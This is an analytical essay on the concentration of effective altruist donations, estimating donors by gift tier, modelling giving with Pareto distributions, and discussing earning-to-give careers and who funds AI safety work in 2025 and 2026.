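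A lot of money also comes from unnamed donors. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 and is not looking for donations, which suggests that it already has one or more very large backers. Coefficient Giving moved over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025. At least one of them probably gave more than $10 million, since otherwise there would have to be more than 20 of them.

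Lightcone Commons shows how hard it is to identify donors even when a fund publishes a list. When it launched in July 2026, it listed Tallinn, Moskovitz, two smaller funds, two named individuals who offered about $200,000 and $100,000 respectively, and two anonymous donors who offered more than $3 million and more than $2 million. The offers totalled about $24 million, but the organisers now expect to distribute about $45 million in the first round. Either the listed donors increased their gifts considerably or other large donors joined them. The current list no longer mentions the two anonymous donors.

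The best evidence for the tier between $1 million and $10 million comes from the Astralis Foundation's pool of well over a dozen donors. No single donor dominates the pool, and the foundation had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 by August. That would average about $4 million per donor if there were 15 donors, or $3 million if there were 20. Most of the donors probably belong in this tier, though some could be giving a few hundred thousand dollars.

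Longview Philanthropy, whose advisory clients give at least $1 million a year, directed over $75 million in 2025. If all of that money came from donors giving at least $1 million, there were at most about 75 of them, or about 25 if they gave $3 million on average. Some of them may also give to Astralis, so adding the two groups together could count them twice.

Coefficient's invitation to people who want to give more than $250,000 a year suggests that its staff expect to find enough donors at that level to justify the effort of working with them, but it is limited evidence of how many there are. Moore counts about 12 organisations that each moved more than $10 million in 2025. That count doesn't show how many large donors there are either, because an organisation can reach that amount with thousands of small gifts.

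The number of people in the upper tiers may be growing mainly because existing donors are giving more. GiveWell raised $616 million in 2025, up 49%, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. The report attributes the growth largely to returning donors, who gave 77% more than the year before.

### Donors in each tier

The survey estimates are for 2018 and need updating. Giving What We Can had about 4,400 members when Rethink Priorities estimated the survey's coverage, and it now has 2.6 times as many. If the number of large donors has grown at the same rate, between about 1,050 and 3,100 people now give $10,000 to $100,000, and between 140 and 420 give more than $100,000. The upper limits in the table are higher than these estimates because many of GiveWell's donors have no contact with the movement and would rarely see its survey.

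| Donor tier (gifts per year) | Estimated number of donors | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,000 to 120,000 | Medium | Moore's count of about 86,000 people in 2025 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Medium | Scaled-up surveys; about 470 pledgers in 2023 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 140 to 600 | Low | Scaled-up surveys; about 35 pledgers and at least ten other donors on one platform |
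| $1 million to $10 million | 40 to 200 | Low | Astralis's donors, Longview's clients, several pledgers |
| Above $10 million | 5 to 25 | Low | Three documented donors; large sums from unnamed ones |

The ranges are judgments, not statistical intervals. Medium confidence means the evidence includes direct counts of people, even if those counts need large adjustments. Low confidence means the number depends mostly on assumptions about average gifts or how much the groups overlap. In the top tier, the lower limit is much more certain than the upper one because it consists of the three documented donors, at least one backer of Macroscopic and at least one of Coefficient's other partners.

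The bottom tier includes many sympathisers who give a small amount once a year. Moore's count may contain duplicates, but it leaves out anyone who gave directly to a charity, so the true number could be higher or lower than 86,000.

The total amount given provides a check on the upper tiers. Donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz gave about $1.2 billion in 2025, if Moore's total of $2 billion is right. Suppose that 90,000 people gave an average of $1,000, that 2,500 gave the survey's average of $28,000, and that 350 gave $300,000. Together they would have given about $265 million, so more than $900 million would have to come from donors who give over $1 million. A hundred people giving $3 million each would cover a third of that, and about 20 donors giving $30 million each would cover the remaining $600 million or so.

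This calculation suggests that the real numbers in the top two tiers are towards the upper ends of their ranges, or that a few unnamed donors give far more than $30 million. Some of the money also comes from companies and foundations that are hard to assign to a person, which would reduce the number of individuals needed. The two upper limits are unlikely to both be right, because 200 people giving $3 million each and 25 giving $30 million each would total $1.35 billion, more than the entire amount available.

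### The forecast of new billionaires

In August 2022 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that there would soon be many more effective altruist billionaires, and bet at even odds on at least ten new ones within five years. Grunewald (2022), in *How many EA billionaires five years from now?*, used a simple model to predict 3.5 new billionaires by mid-2027, and estimated about a 14% chance of at least ten.

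Grunewald started from five existing billionaires: Tallinn, Moskovitz, FTX founders Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang, and an unnamed person who was earning to give. Counting Tuna separately would have made six. With about 9,500 engaged effective altruists at the time, five billionaires meant a rate of 0.053%. For comparison, Grunewald estimated that 231 of 1.3 million living Ivy League graduates were billionaires, or 0.018%. Grunewald used these two rates as the ends of a plausible range and multiplied them by the expected number of new effective altruists, assuming that the movement would grow by about 17.5% a year.

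One commenter pointed out that people were discussing effective altruist billionaires because there happened to be several, so the observed rate was probably higher than the underlying one. Using Ivy League graduates as the lower end of the range partly corrects for this selection effect.

FTX collapsed three months after the forecast. In February 2023 Grunewald removed Bankman-Fried and Wang from the count and noted that the original prediction would now come true only if there were 5.5 new billionaires. The revised forecast was a net gain of about two from the reduced count, with a 90% range from a loss of one to a gain of seven. A gain of two would only have returned the total to its 2022 level.

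Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 changed the outlook again. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, or $112 billion, so their combined stake is worth $140 billion, an average of $20 billion each. All seven are almost certainly billionaires on paper. If all of them count as effective altruists, the number of effective altruist billionaires has risen by a net five since August 2022, somewhat above the original forecast and near the top of the revised range. Seven new billionaires would still not be enough for Patel to win his bet, but it runs until August 2027, and Anthropic's staff or other founders could add to the number.

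Whether the co-founders count is debatable. Grunewald wanted to include only people who identify as effective altruists, and referred to tests such as taking the Giving What We Can pledge or reporting high engagement in the EA Survey. Promising to give away most of a fortune does not by itself meet those tests. If none of the seven qualifies, the known changes reduce the count by two. For an estimate of future giving, where the co-founders donate will matter more than whether they identify as effective altruists.

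Even if the forecast turns out to be close, its reasoning does not match what happened. Giving What We Can grew from 8,455 pledgers in August 2022 to 11,476 in November 2026, or about 7% a year, less than half the growth Grunewald assumed for the movement. Slower growth should have meant fewer new billionaires. The model also used an average rate for the whole membership, but the recent gains and losses were concentrated in two companies. Two of the five billionaires on the original list came from FTX, and both lost most of their fortunes in the same month. All seven possible additions come from Anthropic, so their fortunes also depend on the price of a single stock.

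## Why do a few donors outweigh thousands of ordinary ones?

In any large group of donors, a few will give far more than the rest because income and wealth are very unequal. But with ordinary inequality, the largest of 10,000 donors would usually give only a few per cent of the total. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supplied about 40% of effective altruist giving in 2025, so their share must also depend on who joined the movement, whom it asks for money and how fast its richest donors give.

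### The Pareto distribution

Economists usually describe the top of the income and wealth scales with the Pareto distribution, named after Vilfredo Pareto, who found the pattern in European tax records in the 1890s. Above some minimum, the fraction of people with more than an amount x is proportional to x^(-a). The tail exponent, a, sets how quickly people become rarer as the amounts rise, and a lower exponent means more inequality. If a is 1.5, doubling the amount leaves about a third as many people above it, and multiplying it by ten leaves about one in 32.

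The exponent also fixes how much the richest people hold. If the minimum is 1, the richest fraction p of the group consists of everyone above p^(-1/a). Adding up what they have, and dividing by what the whole group has, gives their share:

p^(1 - 1/a)

When the exponent a is 1.5, the top 1% hold 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, of the wealth. When a is 1.16, the top 1% hold about 53% and the top fifth hold 80%. This is the "80-20 rule", which *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) traces to Pareto's data on land ownership. The formula only works when a is above 1, because otherwise the average is infinite.

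*Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents in the United States, 1916–2019* (Lee, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) estimates American exponents from a century of tax tables. The exponents have been stable since 1985, at around 2 for labour income, 1.5 for total income and 1.2 for capital income. *Consumption, Wealth, and Income Inequality* (Gaillard, Hellwig and colleagues, 2023) uses a household survey that also covers wealth and spending.

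| Quantity (United States) | Tail exponent | Share of the top 1% under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | above 3 | under 5% |
| Labour income | 2 to 2.2 | 8% to 10% |
| Total income | 1.5 | 22% |
| Wealth | 1.4 | 27% |
| Capital income | 1.2 | 46% |

Germany shows the same gap between income and wealth. *Wages and Capital returns in a generalized Pólya urn* (2024) gives an exponent of 1.44 for German wealth in 2021 and cites estimates between 2.42 and 3.96 for income.

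Wealth is more unequal than pay partly because investment returns compound. Someone who invests $100,000 at 4% a year has about $324,000 after 30 years, while someone who earns 12% has about $3 million. Wildauer and Heck (2023) explain in *Was Pareto right?* that random returns produce a Pareto tail if people also save some of their wages, or if a safety net stops them from falling below a minimum. Gaillard and colleagues add that richer people earn higher returns on average and spend a smaller share of their wealth, which widens the gap.

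The model is approximate. When Wildauer and Heck tested it on American survey data, the simple formula fitted wealth well only within the top 1%, and a more flexible version fitted from about the 91st percentile upwards. The model can also overstate concentration at the very top. For Norway's 400 richest people, *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) estimates an exponent of about 1.30, which implies that the ten richest hold 43% of the group's wealth. They actually hold 29% to 37%, depending on the year.

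### The largest of 10,000 donors

Suppose that 10,000 people give in proportion to their wealth, and their wealth follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5. Treating the largest donor as the top ten-thousandth of the group puts their share of total giving at 0.0001^(1/3), or 4.6%. A more exact method divides the largest donor's expected gift by the expected total, and gives 4.1%. A few possible groups include an enormous fortune, which raises this average. In a typical group, the largest donor gives about 2% of the total.

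The answer depends heavily on the exponent, so lower values are worth trying. Lee and colleagues note that the exponent for wealth would be 1.2 if capital income were proportional to wealth. Giving What We Can's 2023 records suggest an even lower exponent for gifts, about 1.12, based on how quickly pledgers became rarer as gifts rose from $5,000 to $25,000.

| Tail exponent | Expected largest gift as a share of the expected total | Largest donor's share in a typical draw | Chance that one donor gives 40% or more |
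|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% | about 2% | under 1% |
| 1.2 | 20% | about 6% | 3% to 4% |
| 1.12 | about a third | about 8% | about 6% |

A donor with 40% of the total would be rare even in the bottom row. The top row probably fits wealth best. Richer people earn higher returns, so capital income should be more unequal than wealth, which would make 1.2 too low for wealth. Lee, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed-k Tail Regression*, estimate 1.5 to 1.8 from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans at roughly current tax rates. The list's figures are uncertain too, since magazines often disagree about the size of the same fortune, as they did about Moskovitz's.

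The 1.12 figure is calculated from gifts, so it already includes any tendency of richer pledgers to give a larger share of what they have. It is also based on two points in the middle of the range. If it held for the largest gifts too, the expected number of pledgers giving $800 million a year would be about 0.0016.

A larger group makes a dominant donor even less likely. With 86,000 donors, Moore's count for 2025, the 4% in the top row falls to 2%.

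### American giving

Donors in the United States gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). The largest donor was MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. She gave 1.2% of the total, or $7.2 billion (Lake, *MacKenzie Scott gave away $7.2 billion in just one year*, 2026).

The 50 donors on the annual Philanthropy 50 list together gave $22.4 billion, or 3.6%. Scott is evidently not on the list, because eJewishPhilanthropy reports that Michael Bloomberg came first with $4.3 billion. Adding her giving brings the share to just under 5%.

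Tax records lead to a similar figure. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the Forbes 400 to their tax returns and found that they gave 0.6% of their wealth a year between 2018 and 2020. Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes* reports that their fortunes have since reached a record $6.6 trillion. If they still give at that rate, they donate about $40 billion a year, or 6% of American giving. They own about 4% of household wealth, so their share of donations is only a little larger than their share of wealth.

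This comparison is somewhat unfair to effective altruism because the United States has many millions of donors, and the formula predicts that the largest donor's share will shrink as a group grows. Giving in some smaller fields is as concentrated as in effective altruism. According to OECD figures quoted on the movement's forum, the Gates Foundation provided $12 billion of the $24 billion in philanthropic funding for international development from 2013 to 2015.

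American charities also raise a great deal from people of ordinary means. Religious organisations alone received $151.6 billion in 2025, a quarter of all giving, and many congregations ask their members for money every week. Effective altruism has almost no equivalent. It raises more from the public for global health than for any other cause, and very little for reducing global catastrophic risks.

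Raising more money from the public would reduce the couple's share slowly. If they kept giving $800 million a year, other donors would have to give an extra $2 billion a year to cut that share from 40% to 20%. At $1,000 each, that would take two million new donors, more than 20 times as many people as gave in 2025.

### Was recruiting Good Ventures luck?

Some members say the movement was simply lucky to find Tuna and Moskovitz. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also suggested luck in an early description, which called effective altruism a niche of philosophers, "techies" and financiers that "happens to include" a couple who might give away billions.

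Chance did play a part in several ways. Tuna met Moskovitz on a blind date. She was in her twenties when she took charge of the couple's giving, and she told The Washington Post (*Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*) that she had "a blank slate", whereas most philanthropists arrive with fixed views after long careers. GiveWell was about four years old when she began her search, and it announced a close partnership with Good Ventures in June 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*.

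In 2024 a forum member argued that Toby Ord and William MacAskill would have thought it extremely unlikely in 2009 that they would attract billions of dollars within a few years. The same member estimated that the couple had multiplied yearly donations by about 100, and that no later donor had come close. That multiple can only apply to the early years, because in 2025 the couple's money made the total only about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Their indirect effect is larger, because Good Ventures has also been the main funder of organisations that recruit other donors, including Giving What We Can.

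Better evidence for luck comes from attempts to recruit similar donors. A co-founder of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can writes that many conversations with wealthy people almost never led anywhere, even when the people talked eagerly about impact. Most gave nothing or a tiny fraction of their wealth. Others settled quickly on a cause or trusted their own judgment over expert grantmakers'. In its early days, 80,000 Hours spent a day hosting one very rich visitor, who eventually gave £5,000. The following week, a one-hour call with Julia Wise, then a social worker, led to a larger donation from her and her husband.

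The case against luck is that Tuna was looking for what GiveWell offered. According to *Facebook Fortune*, advisers told her to start from the couple's passions, but she wanted to know which causes were best. She kept coming back to GiveWell in her research in 2011 and 2012, and few other organisations were publicly trying to answer that question. Someone with her approach had a fair chance of finding GiveWell, but nobody could have counted on that person having such a large fortune.

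### The appeal to technology founders

Luck does not seem to be the whole explanation, because other billionaires followed. By 2022, billionaires were about three times as common among engaged members as Grunewald estimated they were among Ivy League graduates. At least four of the five he counted had made their money at technology companies, if FTX is included. The Anthropic co-founders would fit the pattern too, if they count as effective altruists.

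Founders and traders may find the movement's methods familiar, since they are used to comparing returns and backing projects that will probably fail. GiveWell's founders came from a hedge fund. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by asking wealthy people why they did or didn't join. The failed conversations suggest that many rich people are enthusiastic about the ideas but few make large gifts.

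A movement that appeals to technology founders will tend to get a large share of its money from a few donors, because founders' gifts are so large. The 12 technology donors on the Philanthropy 50 gave $10 billion in 2025, according to Independent Tribune's *TOP 50 DONORS*, while the 20 from finance gave $4.1 billion. Bill Gates and the estate of his Microsoft co-founder, Paul Allen, gave $6.8 billion of the technology total. The other ten technology donors still averaged about $320 million each, compared with about $205 million for the finance donors.

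### How much the very rich give away

A billionaire can give away a much larger share of their fortune than a teacher can of their salary, because personal spending rises far more slowly than wealth. The exponents from Gaillard and colleagues imply that wealth is about 140 times as high at the edge of the top 0.001% as at the edge of the top 1%, but consumption is at most ten times as high. Spending as a share of wealth therefore falls by a factor of about 14, assuming that the same people rank highest on both.

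Most very rich people give only a small part of what they could. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) reprints Forbes estimates of lifetime giving as a percentage of a person's present fortune plus past gifts. Ten of the first 11 people listed have given less than 5%, including Elon Musk (0.06%) and Larry Page (0.03%). The exception is Warren Buffett, at about 32%. According to TBS's *America’s most generous givers*, even the 25 leading American philanthropists gave only $34 billion in the latest year, or about 2% of their combined wealth.

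Effective altruism depends on Tuna and Moskovitz as much because they give quickly as because their fortune is large. In 2025 they gave 4% to 8% of it, which was 6 to 13 times the average rate that Balkir and colleagues found for the Forbes 400. At that average rate, they would have given $63 million to $126 million, and their share of effective altruist giving would have been 5% to 10% instead of 40%.

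### One billionaire and 5,000 engineers

In 2023 a forum commenter suggested that one billionaire is worth about 5,000 Google engineers who each give away 30% of their pay. Another member calculated that an engineer earning $400,000 would give $120,000, and their company would match $10,000 of it. At $130,000 each, 5,000 engineers would provide $650 million a year, slightly more than the $606 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2022. The member had first thought 1,000 engineers might be a better equivalent, and their donations would have come close to what Open Philanthropy granted in 2018.

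Both numbers can be right, because a billionaire gives away different amounts of the same fortune in different years. The number of engineers needed to match a billionaire is the fortune times the share given away that year, divided by $130,000.

| Fortune | Engineers at 0.6% a year (Forbes 400 average) | Engineers at 5% a year (foundation minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 46 | 385 |
| $10 billion | 462 | 3,846 |
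| $20 billion | 923 | 7,692 |

Someone with exactly $1 billion could match 5,000 engineers for only about 18 months. Matching them indefinitely would take $13 billion at a 5% payout, or $108 billion at the Forbes 400's average rate. The assumed gift of $130,000 a year per engineer is also on the high side. Average pay at the senior grade that most Google engineers eventually reach was about $357,000 across the United States at the time, and few effective altruists earn that much. At that pay, each engineer would give about $117,000, and the number needed would rise from 5,000 to about 5,550.

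## How do income and career choices limit the number of large donors?

To give $100,000 a year for many years, an effective altruist has to earn a high income, give away a large share of it, and keep doing both. Each condition rules out most members. The number of large donors is the membership multiplied by the fraction who meet each condition, which is why a movement with thousands of members has so few.

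### A worked example

Suppose that the movement has 10,000 engaged members, close to Grunewald's figure for 2022, and that large donors give half of their annual income. Giving $100,000 a year then requires an income of $200,000, and giving $1 million requires $2 million. According to the IRS, the top 10% of American tax returns in 2022 started at about $179,000, the top 5% at $262,000 and the top 1% at $663,000, so about 8% of returns were above $200,000. About 0.2% were above $2 million, if top incomes follow a power law with the exponent of 1.5 that Lee and colleagues estimate for total income.

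| Filter | Gift of $100,000 a year | Gift of $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged members | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Earn at least twice the gift | 800 (8%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Give half of it away | 80 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| Keep it up for years | 40 (half) | 1 (half) |

The income shares assume that members earn what American taxpayers earn. Many members are students or live in countries with lower pay, but many have degrees that lead to good jobs, so these shares could be too high or too low. The 10% and the final share are both guesses. The final share is higher than the 30% of Giving What We Can's pledgers who still record gifts after five years, because some people give without recording their gifts.

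Forty donors is well below the 140 to 600 people who probably give between $100,000 and $1 million. A few of the others give a smaller share of a larger income. About 50 members of the movement would earn over $1 million, and if 30% of them gave a tenth of their income and half of those kept giving, they would add seven or eight donors. Most of the rest must be people who give from savings or shares, and GiveWell donors who have no contact with the movement.

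The mismatch is much larger for gifts of $1 million, where the example produces one donor and the estimate is 40 to 200. Doubling every share in the right-hand column after the first row would still produce only eight donors. Salaries can't account for the million-dollar donors. Nearly all of them must be giving from wealth, which usually comes from founding a company, trading successfully or owning shares that rose a great deal.

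### What people earning to give donate

The 10% guess looks high compared with what people who say they are earning to give donate. In the 2020 EA Survey, their median donation was $2,000, or 4.58% of income. Only about 30% gave at least 10% of their income. About 13% gave nothing and 38% gave less than $1,000, while 21% gave at least $20,000.

80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* defines the path as typically donating 20% to 50% of one's salary. Most people who chose the "earning to give" label were not yet giving that much, and they gave only a slightly larger share of their income than other members with jobs. Rethink Priorities found that full-time workers gave a median of 3.38% of their income in 2018, and that 24% of them gave at least 10%.

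One explanation for the low median is that many people earning to give had only recently joined. Among those who joined between 2009 and 2014, the median was around 20% of income and $20,000, ten times the figure for the whole group. Another explanation, which Thomas suggested after seeing a similarly low median in the 2017 survey, is that some people save now to give later. These savings would not be counted as donations, and nobody knows how much of the money will eventually reach a charity.

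Total donations depend heavily on income. Rethink Priorities found a correlation of 0.92 between income and donations in 2017, though a few very large donors accounted for much of that correlation. Higher pay did not make the typical member much more generous, since full-time workers earning more than $20,000 still gave far less than a tenth of their income.

The number of people who give more than $100,000 a year should rise as the movement's members age, even without new recruits, if they keep giving the same share of their income. Most members are in their twenties and thirties, while American pay tends to peak between the mid-forties and the mid-fifties. An engineer who gives a fifth of her income donates $20,000 a year when she earns $100,000 and $60,000 when she earns $300,000.

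But some people also stop giving. If only 30% of a group are still giving after five years, those who remain have to give more than three times as much as before to keep the group's total from falling. Thomas followed 184 people across three surveys and found that their donations grew each year, but people who had stopped giving were probably less likely to answer the later surveys. The same problem affects the figures for people who joined from 2009 to 2014. They may have become richer and more generous, or the less generous ones may have left. They also joined when the movement was promoting earning to give much more heavily.

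### 80,000 Hours' changing advice

80,000 Hours began in 2011 and soon became known for the idea of taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It often illustrated its advice by comparing a graduate who did this with one who went to work for a charity. The comparison was memorable and controversial, so journalists tended to lead with it.

80,000 Hours published a correction in July 2015. William MacAskill had asked four staff, including himself, what share of altruistic graduates from a good university should aim to earn to give in the long term, if they were open to any career. They answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. MacAskill called this a straw poll, but it shaped the argument for years.

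He gave several reasons for the low numbers. Effective altruist organisations reported that hiring was harder than raising money, and some people who earned to give could already pay several salaries each. Good Ventures planned to spend billions of dollars over 30 to 40 years, and would need capable people to spend it well. Good ideas also seemed to find funding, as research on AI risk had done within a couple of years. Plenty of people would only want a conventional career, and they could earn to give without changing their plans, so he argued that someone willing to do anything should choose work that fewer people would take.

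The argument was weaker for some causes. A charity that gives cash to poor households can use much more money without hiring many more people, so anyone who thought cash transfers were the best use of funds would want more than a tenth of graduates to earn to give. MacAskill also acknowledged that the staff shortage might be temporary, because new fields such as AI safety could grow and use far more funding. He regretted how prominently he had presented earning to give, but still thought that too few altruistic people outside the movement considered it.

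The correction went too far. In 2016 one of the four staff warned on the movement's forum against overcorrecting, because only 10% of people at that year's EA Global conference planned to earn to give in the long run. Organisations there said they were only slightly shorter of people than of money. 80,000 Hours later acknowledged on its *Our mistakes* page that a post on earning to give had "created a much stronger meme than we intended". On the same page, it says it regrets having held up Sam Bankman-Fried as a model of the path.

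Today 80,000 Hours does not think earning to give is typically the best way to have an impact, but it recommends that many people consider it. It suits people who fit a well-paid job better than the alternatives, who already have such a job and like it, or who are unsure which problem matters most and want to be able to switch to another. The job should do no harm. Startups and quantitative trading (trading based on mathematical models) can pay millions, but 80,000 Hours is unsure how strongly to recommend aiming for a fortune, because people who have one are more tempted to act badly to protect it.

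In the 2024 EA Survey, about 15% of respondents said they were earning to give, which matches the median answer in the 2015 straw poll of 80,000 Hours' staff. But if people still give as they did in 2020, their donations are probably smaller than the staff had in mind. Of 10,000 members, 1,500 would be earning to give, but only about 310 of those would be giving $20,000 or more.

### What a change of career costs

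Suppose an engineer earning $400,000 a year donates $120,000 of it, then stops donating when she moves to a donor-funded safety institute that pays her $150,000. Other donors would need to give $270,000 more a year to replace her gifts and cover her salary, which is more than two donors like her would give. That figure does not include office space, benefits and computing power.

Jeff Kaufman made such a move in 2022, when he left his job as a software engineer at Google to work on detecting pandemics through wastewater. He and his wife, Julia Wise, had given about $2 million over 13 years, or roughly $150,000 a year. 80,000 Hours uses a simplified version of his case in which he earns $250,000 and gives away half, enough to fund almost two charity chief executives at $65,000 each. In a 2023 comment on Rowe's post, Kaufman wrote that he was making about a third of what he had made in industry.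 The couple still donate a significant share of their income, but much less in total, and they expect to do more good through their work.

The median person earning to give donates $2,000, so if they take a job at a charity, the movement loses almost nothing in donations and the added cost is nearly all salary. The trade-off between someone's donations and their work is serious only for the small group who give a lot, and they are also the people most likely to want to work on the problem directly.

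The salaries that donors fund have risen. Another commenter on Rowe's post recalled early effective altruist organisations paying about $15,000 a year. He estimated that by 2023 most advertised jobs paid over $100,000, especially at organisations concerned with the long-term future, and that many staff earned $150,000 to $200,000. A $20,000 gift, which used to cover a full year's salary, now covers a few weeks or months. The commenter thought this was one reason mid-sized donors had become less important, and proposed typical pay of $60,000 to $80,000. Kaufman replied that most people who could earn $500,000 would refuse to work for $50,000, and that some who accepted would burn out.

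AI companies can offer far more because they also pay in shares. In 2025 Anthropic let employees who had been there for at least two years sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Earning $2 million would take 10 to 13 years on a salary of $150,000 to $200,000, and anyone who sold that much must have held at least $10 million in shares. A safety researcher who joins an AI company instead of an institute doesn't need donor funding and may become a donor.

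Who should move depends on comparative advantage, meaning what each person gives up by choosing one path over the other. In the 2016 forum post's example, Jane could donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers, and Joe could donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane is better at both, but the movement gives up eight papers if it raises $100,000 from her and only six if it raises the same amount from two people like Joe. Jane should therefore do research while Joe earns to give. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an organisation whether it would rather have a person's work or, say, $30,000 a year from them.

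### Do enough people earn to give?

A month after the straw poll, Wildeford (2015), whose surname was then Hurford, suggested in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn* that the share of the movement earning to give should be closer to 50%, and possibly as high as 80%. His main reason was that each person working at an effective altruist organisation creates a need for more donations.

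Someone else on the forum guessed 10%, reasoning that the best-paid tenth of members might eventually earn about $1 million a year each, enough to support about ten people at the salaries of the time. If each donor now had to support nine colleagues at $150,000 each, the salaries alone would total $1.35 million, more than the donor's entire income. A ratio of one in ten works only if very large donors pay most of the cost, as Tuna and Moskovitz do.

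In 2023, Rowe argued for more mid-sized donors, such as engineers, doctors and lawyers giving between $1,000 and $25,000 a year. In his example, 5,000 more people giving $20,000 each would add $100 million. He thought an organisation with a few dozen such donors would be safer than one with a single large funder because it could survive losing several of them.

Gregory Lewis, another member, replied that finding 5,000 such people would be very hard and would change little. Open Philanthropy had given about $100 million to animal causes alone in 2022. He put the value of having a variety of donors at around 20%. A charity might do better with $800,000 from a reasonably large group than with $1 million from one donor, but not better than with $2 million from one donor.

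Lewis is probably right that reaching 5,000 donors would be difficult, since that is about 16 times the 310 members who might already give $20,000 or more while earning to give. The size of the effect depends on the cause. An extra $100 million would have added only 5% to effective altruist giving in 2025. In global catastrophic risks, though, it would have matched Moore's estimate of all the money that went through organisations other than Coefficient Giving.

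Nobody has tested how many people would respond to a serious campaign promoting earning to give. Rowe guessed that funders had spent tens of millions of dollars on building the community over about five years, but very little of that on promoting earning to give. A critic pointed out that Giving What We Can, Founders Pledge and Longview each had budgets of over $1 million a year. But Founders Pledge and Longview look for people who are already rich, so only Giving What We Can has been recruiting the donors Rowe wanted.

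The main reply to calls for more donors is that good staff are scarcer than money. The lead recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism commented on Rowe's post that the best candidate for a job often seemed far ahead of the next, perhaps twice as valuable, and that the centre sometimes left a role empty. But Rowe had recently filled about 20 operations roles, and for around 15 of them another candidate also seemed worth hiring. He also doubted that anyone could reliably judge the gap between candidates from about ten hours of interviews and sample work.

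Both accounts can be true, because jobs differ. One commenter suggested that an alignment researcher's replacement might be only a tenth as good. If so, the researcher should not leave to earn money to donate. Someone who narrowly beats another good applicant to an administrative job adds much less by taking it, and might do more good by donating. Many members also apply for these jobs and never get one. Even if talent is scarce, earning to give may well be their best option.

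Even committed high earners rarely give half their pay. A former employee of Alphabet, Google's parent company, recalled that fewer than 30 people joined the effective altruists' yearly donation drive there. Most gave 5% to 10%, while Kaufman and about three others gave far more. The former employee calculated that finding 1,000 donors like Kaufman would take some 300 companies with similar groups, and doubted that there were that many such companies.

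A donor who gives away half of his income found it puzzling that many people accept much lower pay to work for a charity or a government, yet most of them consider it extreme to give away the same amount from a higher salary. Someone who earns $200,000 and donates half has about as much left, before tax, as someone who takes a $100,000 job.

This difference in attitude makes large donors even rarer than the worked example suggests. The example multiplies the shares as if income and commitment were unrelated. If the people most willing to live on less tend to choose direct work, those who stay in highly paid jobs will be less committed on average, and fewer than 10% of them will give half.

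### Donors who took the job for the work

Many of the newest large donors did not set out to earn to give. Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, were interested in charity long before they had money. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that they spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which causes could do the most good.

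Some OpenAI staff became rich in a similar way. Early employees who received shares worth six figures in 2019 could give millions to charity by late 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Their salaries mattered much less than joining before the company was valuable.

These donors still have to be generous and keep giving, and most of their colleagues have made no public promise to give. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites a Financial Times figure of more than 60 current and former Anthropic staff who have taken the 10% Pledge, equivalent to about 1% of the company's 5,300 employees. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark among the pledgers, and estimates that dozens or hundreds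 of other employees have signed. Some staff surely joined for the pay or the technology, but no one has surveyed their reasons.

The 2016 forum post advised people with the strongest prospects in quantitative trading to be slow to leave it. In a later edit, its author made an exception for people who were worried about AI and could work on safety at an AI company, since that might well be better than even an excellent trading job. Someone who took that advice and gave up earning to give to join Anthropic in its first years may now have more to donate than the traders who stayed.

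## Who pays for AI safety work now?

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, and it will probably provide a little over half in 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The fullest list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, in which Manifund estimates what 13 of them gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The table uses the 1 November 2026 edition.

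| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Whose wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy clients, mostly unnamed |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Unnamed backers |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | Well over a dozen donors |
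| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Several donors, unnamed |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11 million | Coefficient and other donors |
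| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10 million | Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Users of its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Many donors, large and small |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** | |

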